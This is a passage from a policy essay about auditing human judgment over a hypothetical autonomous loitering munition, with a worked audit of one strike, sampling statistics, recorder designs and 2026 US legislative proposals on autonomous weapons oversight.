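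*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for managing AI agents in ordinary software, adds that the record of a human decision should include the person's authority to make it. It also distinguishes logs, which a program produces, from audit records, which are subject to rules on storage, access and protection against changes. If a launch computer erases its log every week, auditors who arrive months later will have no log of the attack to examine.

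Several of the eight items concern the colonel's headquarters, so no recorder on the munition could capture them. A force that kept poor files at headquarters would learn little about the judgments made there, even if it fitted every Plover with an excellent recorder and learned a lot about radar signals.

### Auditing the strike at 02:31

Four months after the raid, auditors from outside the colonel's chain of command draw this strike at random. They ask three questions:

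1. Was the weapon within its approved conditions of use?
2. Did the unit follow its orders?
3. Did someone with adequate information and time decide?

**Approved conditions.** Suppose officials approved the Plover for attacks on air-defense radars in thinly populated areas, where jamming causes a navigation error of no more than 500 meters. The target and location met these conditions, and the transmitted data showed an error of 350 meters. But the officials had reviewed version 4.1 of the software, and this Plover had 4.2. The auditors ask the engineers about the update, and the engineers show that it added one radar to the library and did not change how the software matches signals. The auditors accept that the strike was within the approved conditions, and ask the testers to confirm that the update needed no new review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal checks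 into automated systems, would simplify this step by tying each weapons review to a registered state of the software, so the next check would reveal any later change.

**Orders.** The dive happened within the permitted time, and the photographs were just recent enough. But the coordinates didn't match the order, because the lieutenant had entered one corner of the box 400 meters too far east. No Plover found anything in the extra strip, so the mistake had no effect and nobody noticed it until the audit. The auditors conclude that the unit did not fully follow the order, and recommend that a second person read the coordinates back before launch.

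**Judgment.** The auditors need a standard that the army set beforehand, or each will apply their own. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* bases control on the operator's and commander's thorough understanding of the weapon, together with knowledge of the situation on the ground. *SecODD* (2026), which deals with autonomous defense against cyberattacks, gives a sharper test, under which a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can understand an action and override it in the time available. Suppose the army's standard is that whoever decides must have completed the Plover course, studied the photographs and the estimate of civilian harm, and had at least ten minutes and the power to refuse.

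The colonel meets it easily. The computer logged 50 minutes of work on the map and the estimate, and a call to the legal adviser. Before signing, the colonel also typed a note that the radars were seven kilometers north of the village when last seen, and that sixty aircrew would be in danger if the radars survived.

But at 01:50 a patrol reported that one of the radar trucks was driving south. A duty officer opened the message at 01:52, and the lieutenant launched the Plovers 13 minutes later. The auditors find no reply and no sign that anyone told the colonel. In an interview, the duty officer recalls concluding that the truck was only going to refuel. The officer may have thought so at the time or arrived at that explanation later. The auditors therefore find that the colonel exercised judgment over the order, but that they can't establish whether anyone reconsidered it before the launch.

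A superior can act on an answer of "not established" even though it isn't proof of wrongdoing, for instance by requiring duty officers to log a decision on any late message about a target. Nobody would have opened an investigation into this strike, because the Plover destroyed the right radar at a safe distance from the village.

### Patterns across many attacks

A single record can be ambiguous in ways that a few hundred records are not. If a staff approved a search box in 50 seconds, the staff may have been careless, or an experienced officer may have been looking at empty desert.

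An audit can provide useful evidence about what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, the requirement that decisions respond to the relevant facts. Suppose the same staff approves 40 boxes in a month, half of them empty and half with villages inside. If it spends about three minutes on each empty box and 25 on each of the others, it is evidently responding to the villages. If it spends 50 seconds on every box, it probably isn't looking at what is inside. Auditors can't rerun one attack with a family beside the road to see whether the commander would have stopped, but they can check whether decisions vary with the facts across many attacks.

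Override rates, the share of the machine's choices that people reject, need a comparison too. If Plovers had a video link and an abort command, most crews might abort 4% of dives while one crew let all 150 of its dives continue. If that crew's targets were like everyone else's and it checked them equally well, the chance of this would be 0.96¹⁵⁰, or about one in 450. Either the crew had clearer targets or it has stopped checking, and the auditors can watch its videos to find out which. A crew that has stopped checking also won't warn the army about problems with the weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that too much trust in an AI's output makes its failures harder to detect.

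Auditors can also find drift, a gradual change in how units use a weapon. Suppose the approval permits boxes of up to 300 square kilometers, and the average box grows from 80 to 290 over six months. Every attack can still pass the check on approved conditions, but the unit now routinely uses the Plover in a way that the reviewers may have expected to be rare.

Work on civilian casualties offers a partial precedent. The blog post *Playing a blinder* describes a study of American operations in Afghanistan that examined all potential civilian casualty incidents over a period of years and found problems with tactics and policy that a single case would not have revealed. The study started from incidents of suspected harm, whereas an audit would also cover attacks where nobody suspected harm. No armed force seems to have published decision times or override rates for an autonomous weapon, so it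 isn't known how common any of these patterns are.

### How many attacks to sample

A thorough audit of one strike could take days, so auditors will usually check a sample. Suppose 5% of a force's attacks lacked adequate review. The chance that a randomly chosen attack was adequately reviewed is 0.95, and the chance that 60 of them all were is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If 5% of attacks are bad cases, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. This follows from the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%. The total number of attacks hardly matters. The probability is 96.4% if the 60 come from 400 attacks and 95.5% if they come from 4,000.

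Auditors need larger samples to find rarer problems. If 2% of attacks lacked adequate review, a sample of 60 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% did, the chance would fall to 45%, and raising it to 95% would take a sample of about 300 attacks.

Auditors can miss a bad case even when it is in their sample. If the records are so thin that auditors can identify only one in five bad cases, a true rate of 5% will look like 1%, and they will have a 45% chance of finding at least one in 60 attacks. A sample large enough to detect a problem may also be too small to measure how common it is. If auditors find three bad cases in 60 attacks, their best estimate of the rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

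Random selection lets auditors generalize to attacks they haven't checked. They can add a second group chosen for risk, such as every strike within two kilometers of houses, as long as they analyze the two groups separately. Altmann would combine random selection with checks on suspicious events, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could control.

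### Frameworks and recorders that researchers have tried

*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) comes closest to an audit procedure for a military drone. It starts from a framework that Verdiesen and Dignum had developed with Santoni de Sio, which divides oversight into technical, human and institutional layers, and each layer into the time before, during and after use, making nine boxes. For autonomous weapons, two of the boxes are empty, because while the weapon is operating, its operator has no continuing control over how it pursues its goal and no institution supervises what happens. The framework therefore relies heavily on review after use, when the people involved must explain themselves to a body that can question and judge them.

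To fill the gaps, Verdiesen and colleagues adapt a method called the Glass Box. Before a flight, everyone concerned turns general values into rules that somebody can check by observation. After the flight, an operator checks whether the rules were followed. Nobody needs access to the drone's software, which manufacturers often keep secret and many users couldn't interpret. Where a check is slow or expensive, the operator can do it at random intervals.

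Verdiesen and colleagues use the example of an unarmed surveillance drone with no radio contact in flight. It must stay in its area, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid a region of electronic jamming. After landing, a person compares its path with these rules and writes any violation into a debriefing report, which can inform the rules for the next flight. They simulated the planning and evaluation steps on a computer and call the result a "toy example".

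The paper also says that a monitoring process can "guarantee human oversight", which seems too strong. The method suits the questions about approved conditions and orders because a flight path is observable. It can also require observable human steps, such as an approval or a safety check. But an auditor who confirms that the colonel approved the box still doesn't know whether the colonel thought about the village. Also, unlike the drone in the example, a Plover doesn't return with its data.

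Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for such a recorder in robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot, and each entry carries a date, a time and a code for detecting errors. The field for the robot's decisions and the reasons for them is optional. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest entries. An army that adopted the design would have to make the decision field compulsory and copy the entries before they were overwritten.

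According to Robohub (2022), the project built and tested model recorders on robots including the e-puck and the MIRO. It also staged accidents, an idea set out in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), to see whether investigators could use the data. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one from February 2024. Volunteers acted out a day in a warehouse where a worker wore a powered exoskeleton, a frame that helps the arms lift heavy loads. The recorder was supposed to store 12 measurements every second. The worker scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later, the worker collapsed while lifting a box alone. Two investigators who had not seen these events then interviewed the participants and read the data.

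An unplanned fault kept the recorder from storing the muscle-sensor readings. The investigators found no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that the worker hadn't pushed the colleague, but without the muscle data they had little confidence in this. They were much surer about the collapse. Every reading had dropped to zero, and they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. But a broken recorder could also produce a row of zeros, so Winfield and colleagues recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working.

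The investigators later thought they should have read the data before the interviews to ask better questions. They also saw a danger in doing so, because logs are persuasive but record only part of what happened. The test involved one staged accident, two investigators and a cooperative manufacturer. No comparable public test with a weapon seems to exist.

### When the data are missing

The Plover destroys itself and its data when it strikes. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station first, but this works only while the link is up. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, devices send back their records once a broken link is restored, but a Plover that has hit its target cannot reconnect.

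The lost sensor data matters less for auditing human judgment, because the last human decision about the original Plover came at launch. The evidence of that decision is at headquarters, in the order, the settings, the messages and the map. Auditors may be unable to say whether the Plover hit the right target, but they can still check whether the colonel had considered the village.

A worse problem is that records don't go missing at random. Links fail where the jamming is heaviest, which is often where the fighting is hardest and the staff has the least time. Suppose 15 of 300 attacks lacked adequate review, and ten of those 15 are among 60 attacks with no usable record. Auditors who draw 60 attacks from the 240 complete files have about a 77% chance of including an inadequately reviewed one, rather than the 95% or more they would expect. They can partly avoid this by drawing the sample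 from the list of munitions that left the store and treating a missing record as a finding.

The recorded outcome may also be wrong. The Intercept (2020) reports on an unpublished Defense Department study of strikes in Afghanistan. In 90% of the cases analyzed, the first damage assessment from the air missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found. The study's figure covers only cases in which someone found casualties on the ground, so it doesn't show that 90% of all assessments are wrong. But an auditor who reads "no civilian harm" in a file should check whether anyone investigated on the ground.

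### Clicks and reasons

The auditors of the 02:31 strike knew that the duty officer had opened a message, but not what the officer made of it, because logs generally record only actions. The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems, reflects this difference by requiring automatic logs in one article and effective human oversight in another, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes. It can even be unclear who clicked. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest physical keys that operators and commanders must carry and use to fire the weapon, though a busy officer can lend a key to someone else.

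Audits would have better evidence if officers had to record their reasons at the time. The colonel's short note about the radars and the aircrew was better evidence than 50 minutes of logged activity, because it referred to facts about this attack and the colonel wrote it before knowing the result. But people adapt to whatever the auditors count. If the army requires ten minutes of study, an officer can leave the map open for ten minutes without looking at it. If it requires a written reason, officers may soon write "risk to civilians considered and accepted" in every file.

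Auditors can make this harder by searching for repeated wording, interviewing people within days, and changing what they look at from one audit to the next. A headquarters could also put a fake request in the queue, with a hospital in the middle of the search box, to see whether the staff rejects it, but it would need a reliable way to stop anyone from launching. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-ray screens. How well such measures would work in a war is unknown, and Altmann says the possibilities for cheating still need systematic study.

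Hindsight, which Hawley thought had distorted the Army board's judgment in the Patriot case, is easier to deal with. Auditors can judge the decision from the information the staff had at the time, and learn the outcome only after writing down their answer. Investigators of a known disaster can't do this because they already know how it ended.

### Who checks the records

The records of an attack may reveal how well a sensor works, where a unit was and what its intelligence sources knew, so few people outside the armed forces will have permission to read them. In practice, forces therefore mostly audit themselves.

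The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian deaths from airstrikes and found that officials had dismissed many allegations with hardly any evaluation. Its reporters then visited a sample of sites, including some where the military had rejected the allegation and some in Afghanistan that did not appear in the documents. They found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. This was close to an independent audit, although it examined harm rather than the quality of decisions.

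Gubrud and Altmann propose a way for outsiders to check records without reading them immediately. They also call their device a glass box, because its design would be open to inspection, but it is unrelated to the method for drones. Immediately after an attack, a computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from the whole record. Changing a single bit of the record would change the code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code. The armed force keeps the record, while an international organization collects the code and the time of the attack. Months later, when the details are no longer useful to an enemy, the organization asks for the record, calculates the code again and compares the two codes. Altmann expects the delay to be not much longer than a year.

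The scheme would stop a force from rewriting the colonel's note after a bad result became public, but it could not show that the note was honest when the colonel wrote it. The scheme was proposed for weapons that a person operates remotely, so it would need changes for the Plover. Altmann says the version for weapons that destroy themselves still has to be worked out.

Outsiders can contribute evidence even if they never see the files. In PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, said that combining the military's video and intelligence with other organizations' information would give better estimates of harm. The military has objected that visiting strike sites itself would take resources it doesn't have and put troops at risk. Working with groups that already have people nearby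 would avoid much of that.

No audit can undo a strike, and a finding four months later would not help a family in the village. But auditing sooner can reduce how many more attacks go wrong in the same way. If a force makes 80 attacks a month and 5% lack adequate review, about 16 inadequately reviewed attacks will have taken place by the time of an audit at the end of the fourth month. If auditors instead split the same 60 checks into monthly samples of 15, the first month's sample would have a 57% chance of including an inadequately reviewed attack, when only about four had taken place.

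## Rules that would require records and reopen approvals

The imaginary audit of the 02:31 strike depended on the headquarters keeping its messages and the army choosing to read them. The American directive requires neither action, although several of its clauses deal with weapons already in service.

The Department of Defense requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. For the Plover, this means an engineer must be able to find out why the software matched a particular signal. The rule covers equipment, and an army could obey it without ever auditing an attack. After a weapon's first operational trials, the department also tests later changes to the weapon and collects data from it as the director of operational test and evaluation directs.

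The testing rule is precise about changes in behavior. Engineers describe a weapon by its operating states and by a table, called the state transition matrix, that shows which states can follow which. A simple Plover can search, dive or destroy itself. It can go from searching to either of the other two, but a dive always ends in an explosion. Suppose an update lets a Plover that loses the signal halfway down climb and search again. The update adds no new state, but it adds a transition from diving to searching, and under the directive such a change may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. Retesting is sensible because a Plover that has broken off one dive may come down somewhere quite different.

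The monitoring regime that officials must verify before fielding has to cover changes in the weapon's surroundings, the data it receives and its use. The drift described earlier, in which a unit's average search box grows from 80 to 290 square kilometers, is a change in use. But the clause covers only changes that could contribute to failures, and the directive is mainly concerned with failures that lead to unintended engagements. The commander who launched a Plover over the highway without opening the intelligence summary hit an enemy radar, as intended. Because the directive's definition of failure includes human error, a conscientious monitor could treat the unread summary as an error that might have caused harm, but the clause doesn't require anyone to look for it.

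Britain and Australia, both American allies, have described human control to the Geneva expert group as continuing throughout a weapon's life. Britain did so in a 2018 paper on "human machine touchpoints" in weapon development and targeting, and Australia in a 2019 paper on its "System of Control". Reviewing an attack afterward fits this approach, and NATO's targeting process already ends with an assessment of results. But such a review can help establish whether anyone exercised judgment only if someone examines the decision as well as the damage.

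### Who notices a substantial difference

A modified Plover needs a new senior review if its algorithms, its intended missions, surroundings or targets, or the countermeasures it is expected to meet "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive doesn't say how much difference is substantial or who decides. In practice, the service that owns the weapon judges first, because the services submit weapons for review and the working group advises on whether a weapon needs one only when a service or another part of the department asks. The service knows the weapon best, but it has a reason to find the difference small, since it wants to keep using the weapon and would have to prepare the new file.

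The wording helps because it requires officials to compare the weapon with the version they approved, rather than with last month's version. If ten updates each add one radar to the Plover's library, no single update may look substantial, but the tenth version targets ten kinds of radar that the reviewers never considered. The comparison works only if someone keeps a good description of the approved version.

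The clause applies to "modified versions" and variants, so it is less helpful when the weapon stays the same but its surroundings change. Suppose the army moves its Plovers, unaltered, from open country to a coast where fishing boats carry radars much like the enemy's. A strict reader could argue that there is no variant to review, while a looser reader would treat a Plover intended for new surroundings as a variant. In either case, the combatant commander must use the weapon consistently with its approval, which may rule out the coast, but someone first has to realize that the fishing boats matter. The directive's rule on legal reviews has a similar gap, since it covers the acquisition, procurement or modification of a weapon but not a change in where forces use it.

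Even diligent monitors may be slow to detect a change. Suppose 2% of Plover strikes hit the wrong transmitter when officials approved the weapon, and new enemy decoys raise the figure to 6%. The monitors check 50 strikes and raise the alarm if they find at least four mistakes, which would happen only about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. They would detect the rise only about 35% of the time. If they waited for 200 strikes and set the threshold at nine mistakes, they would detect it about 85% of the time, with about the same chance of a false alarm. But by then about 12 strikes would have hit the wrong transmitter. The calculation also assumes that someone finds out what every Plover hit.

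### Three Senate bills

In June 2026, Democratic senators introduced several bills on autonomous weapons. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 4682*, 2026) on June 4. Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 8. The same day, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrats on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee and Armed Services Committee respectively, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

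| | 2023 directive | Kelly | Schiff | Coons and Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Design must allow people to exercise it | Design and employment must enable "ultimate human responsibility" | A designated commander must exercise it | The secretary must ensure that personnel exercise it |
| Records | Data from the weapon after its first operational trials | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | The same, plus the designated commander's identity | Data from the weapon after its first operational trials |
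| What starts a new check | A substantial difference | A significant software update or change in surroundings | Monitoring that shows a need for new tests or legal review | Three years since the last verification |

Kelly's records clause would give auditors much of what they need, but it ties their review to a weak standard. The records must let someone check afterwards whether the department met the bill's main requirement, which is to design and employ weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise ultimate human responsibility. The U.S. Senate text defines this responsibility as "the ability" to exercise informed human agency, including by understanding the situation and supervising or stopping the weapon. A reviewer who applied this definition literally to the highway attack would ask whether the commander could have read the intelligence summary, and the attack might pass because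 the commander could have.

A less literal reviewer could still use the same records to see that nobody opened the summary. But Kelly's and Schiff's records clauses require only that the records "enable" a review after an engagement, not that anyone carry one out. Kelly's clause also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", a limit that a service could invoke for a munition that destroys its own data.

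For the repository in Kelly's bill, the Defense Department would have to collect reports of malfunctions, near misses, and cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no strike followed. The inquiries into the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns couldn't supply such a record. In the earlier example of Patriot crews who caught 98 of 100 misclassifications, a complete repository would have held all 100 cases, and the Army could have worked out how often its crews corrected the machine.

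But people can report only the near misses they see. A crew with a video link could report that a Plover had started to dive on a fishing boat before they aborted, but nobody would learn that the original Plover had nearly selected the boat before selecting a warship. The repository would also leave out the highway attack, in which the weapon did what the commander intended.

Schiff's wording is the strictest on the human role. The Defense Department would have to identify a designated commander as accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", and that commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. The weapon's controls would have to require this judgment, whereas the directive's criteria only require them to allow it. It isn't obvious how controls could require judgment, since an officer can enter a name, a password and a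 typed reason without thinking.

Another problem is that the designated commander is defined as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. For the four Plovers, that would probably be a general several levels above the colonel. The general could be named once for a whole class of engagements, perhaps every Plover strike in the campaign, and might never see the box with the village in it. The general's name in the record would establish who answers for the strike, but it would be little better than the approval as evidence that someone had considered the village.

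Schiff's bill would also bar unmanned platforms that lose communications from attacking targets that no operator had selected beforehand. If a loitering munition counts as an unmanned platform, this could end the original Plover's use as an autonomous weapon, because it gets no instructions after launch. But the bill covers only weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets, so it might not cover a Plover that matches signals by simple fixed rules.

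### Approvals that expire

Coons and Reed's bill would limit approvals to three years, after which a weapon would need a new verification. Reviewers would treat a weapon already in service as if it had never been deployed. This partly solves the problem of who notices a change, because the review would happen even if nobody had noticed one. The bill would also cover weapons that the directive had exempted, unless they fell under its own exemptions, which include supervised defenses against sudden missile attacks.

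Three years is a long time in a war, though. Officials approved the Plover two years before the air raid, so its verification would still have been valid that night, even if the enemy had introduced new decoys every month. Between reviews, the bill would still rely on the monitoring regime, with the weaknesses already described. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would also count as verified. On a strict reading, the variant must resemble a weapon that reviewers examined, so a series of small changes shouldn't extend an approval to a weapon very different from the original, though someone would again have to decide what counts as substantial.

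The second review could be much better than the first, because by then the army would have used the weapon. Reviewers could look at how large the search boxes had become, how old the photographs usually were and how often crews aborted a dive, but the bill doesn't direct them to. Its criteria for renewal are the same as those for fielding, which come largely from the directive, so officials would again verify that trials have shown that the weapon, controls and training "allow" appropriate judgment. However many times they renewed the approval on that basis, they would be assessing the type of weapon rather than a particular attack.

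Coons and Reed try to define "appropriate levels of human judgment," which the directive leaves open. An autonomous weapon would be at level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. The sponsors' summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), describes this as scaling oversight to risk. But the definitions only classify the danger from a failure, without specifying how much human judgment each level requires. The Plover would clearly be at level 2, but the colonel would not learn from this how long to study the map.

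The decision would also rest with fewer officials. Instead of three senior officials deciding at each stage, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify the weapon, and would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first when the decision is about fielding. The under secretary for policy would no longer have a vote.

Two exceptions could weaken the renewals. The under secretary could temporarily waive the updated legal review, for longer than a year, if forces are deploying the weapon in a real conflict, which is when its surroundings and targets are most likely to have changed. A weapon that no operator continuously monitors could also be exempt from all the requirements if the secretary, after a review, finds it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, notifies Congress, and no defense committee objects within 30 days. The original Plover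 might qualify. There is a good reason for this exception, since supervision is no benefit in itself if the supervised weapon kills more civilians. But it would exempt the Plover from the rule that personnel must exercise appropriate judgment because the weapon was found to be safe, even though a weapon can be safe without anyone exercising that judgment.

Schiff's bill does the most of the three to support repeated legal review. It would require continuous monitoring to identify when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for new legal analysis as well as new tests. If the army moved its Plovers to the coast with the fishing boats, the monitors would have to consider whether the weapon needed another legal review, even though nobody had modified it.

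### The defense authorization act

If any of these proposals becomes law, it will most likely be through the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set defense policy. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, and the section on autonomous weapons largely follows Coons and Reed, with substantial portions of Kelly's bill added. The Republican majority accepted the text. The section would write the existing review process into law, create the incident repository, and require weapons to allow supervision and keep records of target selection data and logic. Arms Control Today doesn't mention records of operators' actions, which Kelly's bill covers. If the committee left them out, auditors could still examine why the Plover dived but would have less information about why someone launched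 it.

The bill reached the full Senate on June 15. Its table of contents, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also lists sections on human oversight of the use of force, oversight of the Pentagon's rules of engagement, and a report on progress in reducing civilian harm.

The House draft, by contrast, updated policies on autonomous weapons but did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight and control, according to Rocco in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group campaigns for such requirements, so it isn't neutral. The House passed its bill on July 22 (Speaker of the House Mike Johnson, *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026) by a vote of 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

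Five days earlier, two Democrats and a Republican had introduced a separate House bill. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. This rule is unusually concrete. A commander who checked a suggested target against a fresh photograph would leave evidence of having checked that target. But the rule suits software that recommends targets before launch. When a camera-equipped Plover picks a truck by itself, the commander has no chance to verify the target.

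A motion to move toward debate on the Senate's bill failed 50 to 46 on July 14, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the failure to objections to the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, so the vote is little indication of support for the AI provisions. The last step that LegiScan lists for the Senate bill, on July 27, again concerned a motion to take it up, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House bill but no compromise text. Putting the senior review into law would make it much harder to drop, but without a final act, the review rests mainly on a directive that the department can rewrite, as the president has ordered it to do.

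### Who would do the work

Kelly would rely mainly on the director of operational test and evaluation, who would certify each unsupervised weapon before fielding, have an independent team try to fool or jam it, and publish testing standards within 18 months. The Senate committee's text would make the same office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The directive already relies on the office for standards on collecting data after fielding. But Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

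Congress may not accept that cut, but it shows how a rule can require more work than the available staff can do. Suppose the department has 30 types of autonomous weapon that need verification every three years, or ten a year on average, and the office can properly examine 12 a year. If its capacity fell in line with its budget, it could examine only four a year and would take seven and a half years to examine all 30. Officials would then have to let approvals lapse, stop using weapons that troops depend on, or, as seems most likely, approve renewals without much study.

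The Pentagon's work on civilian harm matters because auditors need to know what a strike hit and who was hurt, and a unit's own report often lacks this information. Kelly's bill would establish a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office under the secretary of defense to coordinate investigations, support training and report regularly to Congress. The Senate's authorization bill includes a section on a progress report, and Senator Gallego asked in a letter whether the autonomous warfare group had staff for this work. Lawmakers evidently don't take the present arrangements for granted. Without such staff, an incident repository would mostly contain malfunctions that crews noticed, with few reports from the villages where the weapons landed.

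Auditing a sample of attacks would take much less work than certifying weapons. If two auditors each spent three days on each of 60 strikes, the sample would take 360 person-days, less than two people work in a year. An army that lacked the resources to renew every approval on time could still do this, provided its units had kept the records.

### Cost, delay and disclosure

The strongest objections to these rules concern speed. Coons and Reed themselves argue that China and Russia are adding AI to their forces at an accelerating pace, and that falling behind could cost the United States its military advantage. They think rigorous oversight is "not a brake" and lets the military adopt AI with confidence. That may be true over ten years, but it is less plausible in a week when the enemy has learned to jam a weapon and the fix is awaiting review.

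New checks could make weapons more dangerous by delaying corrections. Suppose the Plover mistakes a certain ferry's radar for a military one, and engineers can correct this in two days. If every significant update requires four months of testing, the army has to keep using the faulty version, ground the weapon, or describe the correction as insignificant. Engineers may also save up small corrections to avoid repeated reviews. A sensible rule would let the army install a correction that only narrows what the weapon attacks after a short test and complete the review later, but would require the review first for an update that widens the list of targets.

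People may be less honest if a record can end their careers. Kelly would model the incident repository on aviation safety reporting, which works largely because pilots can report their own mistakes without expecting punishment. The bill would also let operators report worries about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal. Schiff's records would name the accountable commander so that someone could check compliance. Both aims are reasonable, but the same file can't serve them equally well. The duty officer who opened the patrol's message at 01:52 might explain candidly to a safety researcher why the truck seemed unimportant, but say much less to someone deciding on a reprimand. An army could separate the two processes, using automatic logs for compliance and confidential interviews for learning, though investigators of a serious violation would want the interviews too.

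The bills answer the objection about disclosure more fully than any other, but they do so by keeping the records from the public. A list of the situations in which the Plover picks the wrong target would be extremely useful to an enemy. Kelly would therefore subject the repository to the usual secrecy rules and give Congress classified briefings on it twice a year, while publishing the testing standards as far as possible. Members of the defense committees could then ask how often crews overrode their weapons and whether the figure was falling. The public would know the standard a weapon is supposed to meet, but not how the people using it had behaved.
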